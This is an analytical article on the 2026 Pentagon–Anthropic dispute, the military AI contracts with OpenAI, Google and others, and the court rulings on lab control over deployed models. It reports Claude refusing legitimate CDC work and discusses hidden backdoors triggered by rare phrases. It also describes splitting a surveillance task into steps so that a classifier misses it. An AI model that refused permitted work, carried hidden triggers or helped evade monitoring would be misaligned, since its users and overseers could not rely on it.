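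Amodei wrote that partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, are vital to defending democracies, and that fully autonomous ones may become critical to national defence. He offered to work with the department on making the models reliable enough, and said it had not accepted. Dozens of researchers from OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, told the court that current systems cannot "safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Google competes with Anthropic and has also invested in it.

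Anthropic's knowledge of how its model fails was worth more because the department was cutting back its own testing. The department had halved its operational testing office the year before, and Hegseth's memo had just told officials to remove obstacles in testing. With strong independent testing, the department could reasonably reply to Anthropic's reliability objection that the military is used to dangerous and imperfect weapons, can test them itself, and has to weigh their errors against those of frightened soldiers. If models become reliable enough, Anthropic will have to drop the objection or find another one.

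Anthropic's argument about surveillance does not depend on Claude making mistakes. Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal very little, and no agency has enough staff to study them all, but AI could automatically combine them into a detailed picture of every American's life. Congress wrote the existing laws when this was impractical, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent it. Amodei also warned Michael that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user had intended.

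If the law is out of date, Congress should change it. A company that fills a gap in the law through a contract is making public policy without a vote, even if the policy is a good one. Anthropic can answer that it was setting terms for its own product and that the government could buy others. That answer is convincing because other vendors existed, but their existence also meant that Anthropic's limit could not protect Americans from surveillance with another company's model. Only a law, or similar limits at every lab, could provide that protection.

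The two sides agreed on more than their public statements suggest. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions, and said his limits covered "high-level usage areas" rather than individual operations. They still disagreed about whether a supplier could rule out a few lawful uses and keep the military as a customer. Hegseth objected to any such exception, however narrow, so better definitions of surveillance and autonomy might not have been enough for a deal.

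### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new version dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would instead publish "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" on its safety goals and "Risk Reports" on the dangers of its models.

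Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that some of the strongest safeguards would be very hard to achieve without coordination across the industry, and that the political climate had turned against regulation.

The first argument is reasonable, but every lab can make it, and a lab that will pause only if it is clearly ahead may never pause in a close race. The reports do give outsiders something to check, which a private decision to continue would not.

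The dates alone are not evidence that the Pentagon dispute caused the change. Hegseth's demand concerned use limits, which fall largely outside the framework. Lin's account of the negotiations mentions no request to alter the framework, and Anthropic's stated reasons concerned competitors and regulation. The timing did make the company's position harder to explain. On 24 February, Anthropic gave up a pledge partly because other developers would not stop when it did. Two days later, Amodei refused to give up two limits that other vendors did not insist on.

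## February to July 2026: the classified agreements with OpenAI and seven other companies

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks on the night of 27 February, within hours of Hegseth's post against Anthropic. On X, Sam Altman named a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force among the company's most important safety principles. The department "reflects them in law and policy, and we put them into our agreement," he wrote, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) reported. Most of the contract language OpenAI has published consists of existing law and department policy, and only one clause clearly goes further.

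### The deal as OpenAI described it

The next day OpenAI published three limits on the military's use of its technology: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems. It claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified deployments, including Anthropic's. It also said it had asked the department to offer the same terms to every lab, and that it opposed the supply-chain-risk designation.

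OpenAI based the claim as much on how it would run the models as on the contract. The models would run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI would operate its own "safety stack", the safeguards in and around the model, including classifiers it could update. It would not supply models without safety training. The cleared engineers and safety researchers it had promised would be a further check. OpenAI added that other labs, which it did not name, had reduced or removed their guardrails for national-security work and relied mainly on usage policies. Albergotti had reported much the same about Google and xAI.

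OpenAI said it had held back from a classified contract until then because its safeguards were not ready. But Altman called the deal "definitely rushed", as The Intercept noted, and OpenAI was amending it within three days.

### What the wording forbids

The published clauses first permit the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". They then set limits on that permission, some of which narrow it very little.

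The department may not use the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons wherever a law, a regulation or the department's own policy "requires human control". If no rule requires human control, the clause has no effect. According to a July letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The department's main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgment is a looser standard than control, so a department lawyer could argue that no existing rule requires human control. On a more generous reading, the directive's "human judgment" is a kind of control, and the clause turns a policy that the department can rewrite into a promise to a supplier. That promise has some value, but it does not ban autonomous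 weapons. Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, contrasts OpenAI's terms with the stricter terms from Anthropic that the Pentagon had rejected.

OpenAI also repeated the directive's requirement that the military rigorously test any AI in autonomous systems before deploying it. Hegseth's January memo had just told officials to remove obstacles in testing, so a contractual duty to test may matter more than it appears to.

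OpenAI's better argument about weapons is that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which the agreement's cloud-only rule does not allow. This is convincing for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, but less convincing for a command system with a working connection. That system could still send sensor data to a model in a data centre, receive a choice of target and pass it to a weapon.

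The clause on high-stakes decisions applies only to decisions that already need a person's approval "under the same authorities". If no law or policy requires a person to approve a scoring system, the published clause does not cover it, even though OpenAI gave social credit as an example of what it would refuse to support.

The original surveillance language depended just as much on existing law. Intelligence work had to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and with the main surveillance statutes and directives. The department could not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities". Critics quickly pointed out that much surveillance is lawful. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, wrote that employees should assume the company had "caved" and presented it as not caving,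 according to a Verge report reposted by the site techyes. The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could have taken over the contract without running into the problem that had led Anthropic to lose it.

On 2 March OpenAI published two additional sentences for the agreement. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the department "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of such people, including through buying or using commercially acquired personal data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Altman's admission that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The two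 sides had reportedly not signed the revision by 3 March (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns*, 2026).

Only the sentence about commercial data can credibly be read as forbidding something the law allows. A government lawyer could argue that its opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", limit the ban to what existing law already prohibits. But agencies can generally buy such data lawfully, so that reading would leave the reference to buying it without effect, and courts usually avoid such interpretations of contracts. Other words narrow the clause more reliably. "Intentionally" and "deliberate" could allow surveillance that the department calls incidental. "U.S. persons", which in surveillance law mostly means citizens and permanent residents, excludes tourists, foreign students and many other people living in the country.

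Amodei had said that commercially bought data was the gap in the law that worried him most. The department accepted language on that point in OpenAI's amendment on 2 March, the day before Hegseth signed the designation of Anthropic. The surveillance limit alone therefore probably did not make a deal with Anthropic impossible. Neither side has published the final Anthropic draft, so a difference in wording may still explain part of the break.

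OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that a later change could not loosen the limits. This would be a valuable protection, since a defence secretary can rewrite a directive without asking Congress. The published clauses only partly support the claim. They date Directive 3000.09 to 25 January 2023, but only in the sentence about testing. The ban on directing weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" and the surveillance clause to "applicable" directives, both without dates. The unpublished text may fix a date for all the rules.

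### Who would notice a breach?

The published wording names no one to decide whether the department has broken the limits. OpenAI says its cloud hosting lets it "independently verify" compliance, because it runs the classifiers. If it has full discretion over them, it could block a request without first proving a breach, which is a stronger power than any clause would give it. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its limits through the technology.

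When the Pentagon accused Anthropic of wanting a veto, it was objecting to the same power to block requests in real time. OpenAI's contract allows all lawful purposes, but the public documents do not show what happens if an OpenAI classifier blocks a request that the department considers lawful.

The answer may be in the "System Oversight" section of the released 27 February contract, but the government blacked that section out. The Intercept quotes a clause on OpenAI engineers who will work inside the military, helping government employees set up and use the system. The department can send them to "warfighting support settings", including regional commands. OpenAI has said publicly that its staff will also act as a check on the customer, which the released text neither confirms nor contradicts.

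In a letter to Amnesty International on 12 May, OpenAI (2026) said that if it found activity that broke the rules, it would "work with the Department to remediate". It described most of its safeguards in the future tense ("We will incorporate technical guardrails"), which suggests that some of them were not yet running ten weeks after the deal. It also told Amnesty that the three limits "are included" in the agreement. The agreement does cover all three subjects, but its published clauses on weapons and automated decisions are much more conditional than the limits OpenAI states.

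If the department violated the contract, OpenAI's last resort would be to end it. "As with any contract, we could terminate it," OpenAI wrote, adding that it did not expect a violation. Ending the contract would stop future use of OpenAI's models but would not undo what the department had already done with them. OpenAI would also face a risk that ordinary suppliers don't, because the government might treat it as it had treated a competitor that insisted on its own limits. On the day OpenAI signed, the government told every agency to stop using that competitor.

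### An example: buying location data

Suppose the security office at a large American air base wants to find foreign agents who are watching the base. It buys a broker's location data on 400,000 phones that came within 30 kilometres over six months. Each row has a phone's advertising number, a time and a position, but no name. The office asks the model to pick out phones that often stop near the fence, work out where each one spends the night, and list the other places it visits. The model returns 900 phones. Almost all belong to Americans, including delivery drivers, aircraft enthusiasts and members of a group that protests at the gate.

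Buying the data is probably lawful. Warren wrote that the department regularly acquires commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. The Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Carpenter v. United States*, which generally requires a warrant for long-term phone-location records, concerned records that police obtained from phone companies, not data for sale on the open market. Fortune (2026) describes the legality of analysing such data at scale as murky, so the department can readily argue that it is allowed.

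Under the language of 28 February, the office could probably go ahead. It has a lawful purpose. The data was openly for sale, so the department could deny that it is "private information". The search covers one place and one stated concern, so it is hard to call "unconstrained".

The 2 March amendment makes the search much harder to defend. The clause mentions bought data, and this data is identifiable because the house where a phone spends every night reveals who owns it. The office's best remaining argument is that it was looking for foreigners and the Americans were in the file by accident. The search is allowed if "deliberate" means setting out to watch Americans, but forbidden if it means knowingly running the movements of hundreds of thousands of Americans through a model. OpenAI's spokesperson Kate Waters took the stricter view in a statement to The Verge, saying nobody could use the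 system to analyse Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". But she was describing the contract, and her words are not in the published clauses. The promise to keep out intelligence agencies like the NSA may not rule out the search either, since a base security office is not an intelligence agency.

OpenAI would also have to notice this use of its model. Coordinates in an American city and a request to find where people sleep would be enough to trigger a classifier trained to look for this. The classifier might miss the same job if the office split it into steps, for instance by asking the model to write a program that groups positions by time of day and then running the program itself. If the classifier did block the request, the office could give its file to another company's model.

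### The agreements of 1 May

By May the department had several other companies to turn to. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies whose AI the department would put on classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department named seven of them in the morning and added Oracle a few hours later, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, OpenAI and SpaceX were already supplying the department, and the new agreements extended the use of their models to everyday operations.

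The networks are at Impact Level 6 (Secret) and "Impact Level 7", which is above the department's usual scale and probably means Top Secret systems. The department gave almost no contract details. According to Warren, it disclosed only that the agreements allow "lawful operational use". As evidence of success so far, the department said that more than 1.3 million staff had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. Those figures don't measure how often the AI was right.

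Of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google and xAI train frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly run data centres, although Microsoft and Amazon also make models. NVIDIA designs chips and publishes some open models. Reflection is a young company that, as Warren pointed out, had not yet released a model. She asked why the department had chosen it and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr., though she did not claim that anyone had.

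When a cloud company hosts another company's model, the developer's limits may not apply. If Microsoft hosts an OpenAI model on a Secret network under Microsoft's own agreement, OpenAI's clauses bind the department only if Microsoft's agreement repeats them. Anthropic had the same problem when agencies used Claude through Palantir.

The Pentagon said it signed so many companies to avoid depending on one of them, which its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, called a priority, according to Tom's Hardware. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials also hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. Both motives are plausible. A lab that insists on a limit has little leverage if the customer can switch to another model on the same network.

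### Google's terms, and how little anyone knows of xAI's

On 27 April Google amended its existing Pentagon contract to put Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Information revealed the terms, relying on one person familiar with the matter, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites its own source for the "all lawful use" standard but attributes the more detailed terms to The Information. Most of what follows therefore depends on one unnamed person, although The Information's report quotes the contract's wording and Google did not publicly dispute it.

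CGTN (2026) reproduces the main clause, in which the parties agree that the system is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and "should not be used for" them, without "appropriate human oversight and control". The clause has some advantages over OpenAI's published clauses. It does not depend on what current law requires, and it expressly counts target selection as part of autonomous weapons.

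But it is weaker as a promise, because "should not" in a contract usually expresses a hope, while "shall not" usually creates a duty. The final condition, "without appropriate human oversight", is also ambiguous. If it applies to surveillance as well as to weapons, mass surveillance with such oversight would be acceptable. The signed document is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether another clause resolves this. Google's own statement, which 9to5Google printed, has the same ambiguity. The agreement reportedly gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

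Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. This can be reasonable, since filters designed for the public can block ordinary military questions. Much depends on undisclosed details, including whether Google may decline a request and whether some filters, such as those against biological weapons, cannot be changed. If the report is accurate, this is the clearest known case of a lab giving the state a say over how its model behaves. Google could have refused this term, but it had just seen what the government did to Anthropic.

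Google has kept some control by choosing its projects. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware summarizes. Google can decline a project without a contract clause, but doing so does not limit how the military uses Gemini once it has the model.

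xAI reached its own deal for classified systems in February, days before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic, and published no terms. Tom's Hardware groups it with Google and OpenAI as having granted broad access. Albergotti's unnamed sources said that xAI had accepted all lawful uses and removed some restrictions from its models. Warren asked how its February terms differed from the May ones.

| Company | Permitted uses | Known limits | Control of safety filters | Still unknown |
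| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans; no directing of autonomous weapons or high-stakes decisions where existing rules require a person | OpenAI says it has full discretion | Redacted oversight section; whether the May terms differ from February's |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" (one source) | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight | Google must help adjust them on request (one source) | Signed text; whether Google can refuse an adjustment |
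| SpaceX (xAI) | All lawful uses, according to unnamed sources | None public | Some restrictions removed, according to unnamed sources | Nearly everything, including the February text |
| Reflection | "Lawful operational use" | None public | Not public | Which model it will supply |
| NVIDIA | "Lawful operational use" | None public | Not public | Whether it supplies models, software or both |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | "Lawful operational use" | None public | Not public | Which models they host, and whether the makers' limits apply |

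The Defense Department has the information to fill most of the gaps. OpenAI's terms are the best documented partly because it published some of them, so the other companies' silence does not prove that they agreed to fewer limits.

### OpenAI's principles of 8 July

OpenAI next tried to turn its contract limits into a general policy. Its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) sets out principles for all the company's work with national-security and law-enforcement agencies, including its existing Pentagon work. David Kris, who once led the Justice Department's national security division, helped with the process, and the company held listening sessions with employees. OpenAI said its contract restrictions were "consistent with" the principles.

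OpenAI's July principles are more permissive on weapons than its February announcement, which ruled out any use of its technology to "direct autonomous weapons systems". The July document prohibits systems that find, select and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". A person does not have to approve each action, but people must decide in advance what type of target the system may attack, in what area, for how long and under what constraints. A commander could therefore send out drones to destroy any tank in a given valley for the next two hours and let the drones choose the tanks. Amodei's definition of a fully autonomous weapon would probably cover those drones, but the July policy would allow them after "heightened scrutiny". The policy is close to the Pentagon's own directive, which also uses the word "appropriate".

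There is a case for this position. A mine or a homing torpedo also attacks without a new human decision, and a person who has set tight limits on time and place may exercise more judgment than one who approves a target every few seconds. OpenAI makes this point well in the principles, warning that reviewers may defer to the system or lack the time to check it. It says it will look at whether a system allows real human judgment and not only "whether a human is nominally in the loop". No clause in its published contract goes that far. But the contract still has the stricter-sounding limit, and if a dispute arose, the department could cite the July document as evidence of what OpenAI had meant by it.

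The principles' surveillance rules protect everyone within a government's jurisdiction, including the foreign students and tourists whom the March amendment left out. But their ban is narrower. It covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, along with abuses such as retaliating against people for exercising their rights, and it does not mention bought data. The air-base search would have an authorized purpose and some constraints, so it might be allowed under the July policy and forbidden under the March clause.

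OpenAI also came to expect less visibility into how its models were used. In February it had promised to verify independently that nobody crossed its lines. In July it wrote of sensitive environments "where our visibility may appropriately be limited", and said that overseeing the government's use of AI was a job for public officials. It said high-risk deployments should let officials with the right authority and access check how agencies use the models, with audit logs or classifiers added "where the risk warrants". This division of labour is sensible if inspectors general and congressional committees can do the work. On 18 August, OpenAI launched a programme to help such bodies build the expertise (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026), which implies that they do not yet have enough of it.

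OpenAI plans to apply the principles case by case, building up precedents as a common-law court does. Courts publish their decisions, but OpenAI promised to share its precedents with its own staff, so outsiders may never learn what it decided about a particular weapon.

### Congress asks questions and has not legislated

Warren wrote to Hegseth on 23 March about Anthropic's designation and the meaning of "all lawful use". She wrote again on 6 July, complaining that the department had since given Congress no details of its contracts beyond that general standard. She asked for the full terms with all eight companies, and whether the department had offered any of them language it had refused to Anthropic. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since 28 February, whether the department uses AI to analyse bulk data on Americans, whether it uses AI to select targets, and how it checks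 the results. She set a deadline of 20 July, and no reply appears to have become public.

Warren strongly opposes the administration, and the letter calls the Iran campaign an illegal war. The questions about contract terms do not depend on her politics, though, and the department could answer most of them without revealing how it fights. She could not compel it to answer because she was in the Senate minority.

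At the end of April, Axios judged that Congress was still "far from passing" guardrails on military AI, and warned that without a law the labs' red lines would remain open to loopholes. Such guardrails would usually go in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill, which Congress has lately finished in December. Unlike any of the contracts signed so far, a clause in that act would bind the department whichever company's model it used, and would still apply if a lab rewrote its policy.

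By the department's own argument against Anthropic, elected officials should decide these questions, and a statute would be the most direct way for them to do it. OpenAI said in July that it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A law that copied OpenAI's existing limits would not restrict the company further, and if it also bound competitors, they could not gain an advantage by accepting fewer limits. But OpenAI's announcement endorsed no particular bill. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's list of questions for OpenAI's national-security strategist still included which uses the company wanted Congress to restrict.

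## March to December 2026: what the court cases revealed about control of a deployed model

Anthropic sued the Pentagon twice on 9 March 2026, once in a federal trial court in San Francisco and once in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). It won the first case in August and lost the second in September. To argue the cases, both sides had to file sworn statements about how much control a lab keeps over its model after the military installs it, which the published contract terms leave vague.

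Anthropic's main witnesses were Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of its public-sector business. Both had a reason to play down the company's control over Claude, because the Pentagon's case depended on that control. But the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems the witnesses described, so one of their engineers could have contradicted the testimony. The government offered no such evidence, and Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco treated the witnesses' technical account as undisputed.

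### What Anthropic can do to an installed model

Once Claude Gov is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot read users' prompts, alter the model or switch it off, according to Ramasamy's sworn account, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California adopted in its August order. Anthropic supplies the model to the department or its main contractor and has no further role in the deployment. The weights of an installed copy stay fixed, so it cannot degrade as Anthropic introduces new data, a problem that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had warned of and called "drift".

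Anthropic also cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. To update it, the company trains a new model that replaces the old one. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. They check its security, give it prompts that resemble real military work, and compare its answers with baseline results and people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback. The Pentagon decides whether to install the model.

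In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas divides Anthropic's restrictions on Claude into three kinds, the first of which is training. Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and to follow a constitution that covers broader values such as privacy and political freedom. Lin also lists three layers in her order and shows how they differ between the public model and the Pentagon's.

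| Restriction | Public Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Shapes what the model will and will not do | Also present, adjusted for government users |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervenes | Gives prompts a risk score that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot block anything |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's full published rules | Fewer limits, though it bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

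The usage policy is a contract term that Anthropic cannot enforce technically. The risk scores could help the Pentagon catch an employee who misuses Claude, if someone there reads them, but they do not help Anthropic monitor the Pentagon. Only Claude's training can stop a military user from using the model in a particular way.

In March, the commentator thezvi had given a different account, based on private sources, in which classifiers could block requests to Claude Gov and Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. Those sources may have been describing another agency's installation. The sworn account is better evidence about the Pentagon's installation, and according to it Anthropic has much less oversight.

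### The claim the Pentagon dropped

Michael's four-page memo of 2 March contained the government's entire reasoning for the designation. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He did not explain how Anthropic would reach a model on a closed network. In a sworn declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

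A week later he filed another declaration that omitted the claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. On 12 May the government's lawyers wrote to the D.C. Circuit to update statements in their brief and a declaration, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The docket entry does not identify them. By the summer, the government was telling Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". It abandoned the claim in the appeal as well, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's analysis, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

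Lin took the change as a sign that the government had invented its reasons afterwards. Michael may simply have learned how the system worked and corrected himself. But the Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025 and tested each model before deploying it, so he could have asked his own department before Hegseth signed anything.

The government replaced its earlier argument with "model poisoning", the claim that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future model before delivering it. This is technically more plausible, because nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will do, and testers find only the behaviour they think to look for. A model that misbehaved only after a rare phrase could pass every test. Hegseth's goal of installing new models within 30 days of their public release would also give testers less time to find such a fault.

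However, any AI company could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. It had audited Anthropic's existing technology for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new model, so Lin did not consider the risk from future models an emergency. To single out Anthropic, the government had to show a particular reason to distrust the company, and it relied mainly on their public quarrel over the contract.

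### The refusals on record

Lin's order describes only one incident in which refusals hindered a government user. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin does not describe the prompts, but they may have concerned dangerous germs, since a public-health agency has to ask about these and Anthropic restricts help with biological weapons. Anthropic said it had worked promptly on a solution, but an email from the contract talks describes the problem as only "almost resolved", so the fix was probably not immediate.

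Ramasamy also testified that, apart from the negotiations over usage limits, government customers had only praised Claude's performance. That testimony is hard to reconcile with the CDC's experience.

The incident supports both sides' arguments. Claude refused legitimate government work, and the CDC needed Anthropic's help to fix the problem. But Anthropic did help, and the CDC had been using a version that Anthropic had not built for government. The order mentions no refusal by Claude Gov. If the Pentagon had an example, it had a strong reason to cite it, unless the details were classified.

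Katsas wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion", though he does not identify them in his opening summary. He also relied on a recent dispute about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which he said left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. The dispute appears to be the incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude and Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection.

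A dispute about a contract clause does not show that the software will fail, because the clause does not change the software. The Pentagon's doubt would be reasonable only if Anthropic had trained the same limit into Claude. Anthropic could conceivably have done so for surveillance, since it trains Claude to respect privacy. Such a limit seems less plausible for a military raid, and the government produced no evidence that Claude had refused to assist with one.

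### Two laws and two definitions

The Pentagon used two laws to exclude Anthropic. Lin reviewed the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Hegseth also made a determination on 3 March under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Both laws let the government exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk", but they define the term differently.

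Section 3252 covers "the risk that an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national-security system to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade it. The definition covers every stage of a system's life, from design to maintenance. Section 4713 applies to "any person" who might sabotage information technology, maliciously add functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it for similar purposes.

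| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | To "subvert" a system | To "manipulate" a product |
| What the government may exclude | A supplier of the Pentagon's national-security systems | A supplier of information technology to an agency, directly or as a subcontractor |
| Notice to the supplier beforehand | The statute does not require it | Required, unless an urgent security need justifies a delay |
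| Which court decided | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, which alone may review these cases |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld, 2–1 |

Under either law, the secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available.

In court, the government interpreted its § 3252 designation narrowly, although Hegseth had announced in February that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told Lin that defence contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. It said they could also use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national-security system, because Anthropic would not be their formal subcontractor.

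### Judge Lin: punishment for speaking out

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, and the § 3252 designation. In her opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" and rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a saboteur for disagreeing with it.

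On 27 August she made the result final in her court by granting summary judgment, which settles a case on undisputed facts without a trial. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, and the evidence came largely from the government itself. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

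The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin rejected this for two reasons. First, the military had worked under Anthropic's limits for two years without calling the limits a security risk, and had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance during that time after an 18-month review. Second, the government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract permitted. Any such risk would have remained if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so its refusal could not explain the designation.

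She found no "articulable basis" for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The government's conduct was evidence against that suspicion. Hegseth had threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, Michael told Amodei the day after the designation that a deal was close, and the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's newer model.

Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the § 3252 definition. The law targets covert acts, such as hidden malicious code, and Anthropic had argued openly for contract terms. The government had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said a 2025 reorganization had given his office the task, but the regulation had not changed. He finished the memo one business day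 after Hegseth ordered the designation, and the department did not record which milder measures it had considered. Lin held that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to respond before the designation, which might have corrected Michael's mistake about how the technology works.

Anthropic's victory was partial. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and found that five agencies, including NASA, had taken only interim steps. She also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means. But the government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to order contractors to cut ties with Anthropic, and did not try to defend that part of his announcement.

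At the summary-judgment hearing on 30 July, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. Its lawyer would not answer yes or no (Parloff 2026, live coverage, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). Lin cited the exchange in her ruling as a warning of where the government's argument could lead.

### The D.C. Circuit: what Anthropic does, not why

The appeals court had seemed less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered the case, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against letting judges manage how the military obtained AI in wartime.

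At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". The Justice Department's lawyer warned of built-in red lines "that the government isn't aware of", and Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

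On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that the words "any person" and "otherwise manipulate" do not require malice. He found that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security tasks that the department thought its contract allowed.

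The majority accepted that Anthropic could not reach an installed copy of Claude Gov, since the government no longer claimed otherwise. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Anthropic's past refusals and its concerns about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy supported that conclusion.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and given it a fair chance to respond, though only afterwards. It found that national security justified the haste because the Iran war had begun within days of the dispute. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months despite calling the threat urgent. This objection is good but not decisive, because removing a tool from military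 systems at the start of a war might be riskier than keeping it for a while. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

Katsas's interpretation fits the plain meaning of "manipulate", and judges have good reason to defer to the military about which tools it can rely on in war. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* similarly argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side, while groups ranging from retired officers to employees of rival labs supported Anthropic.

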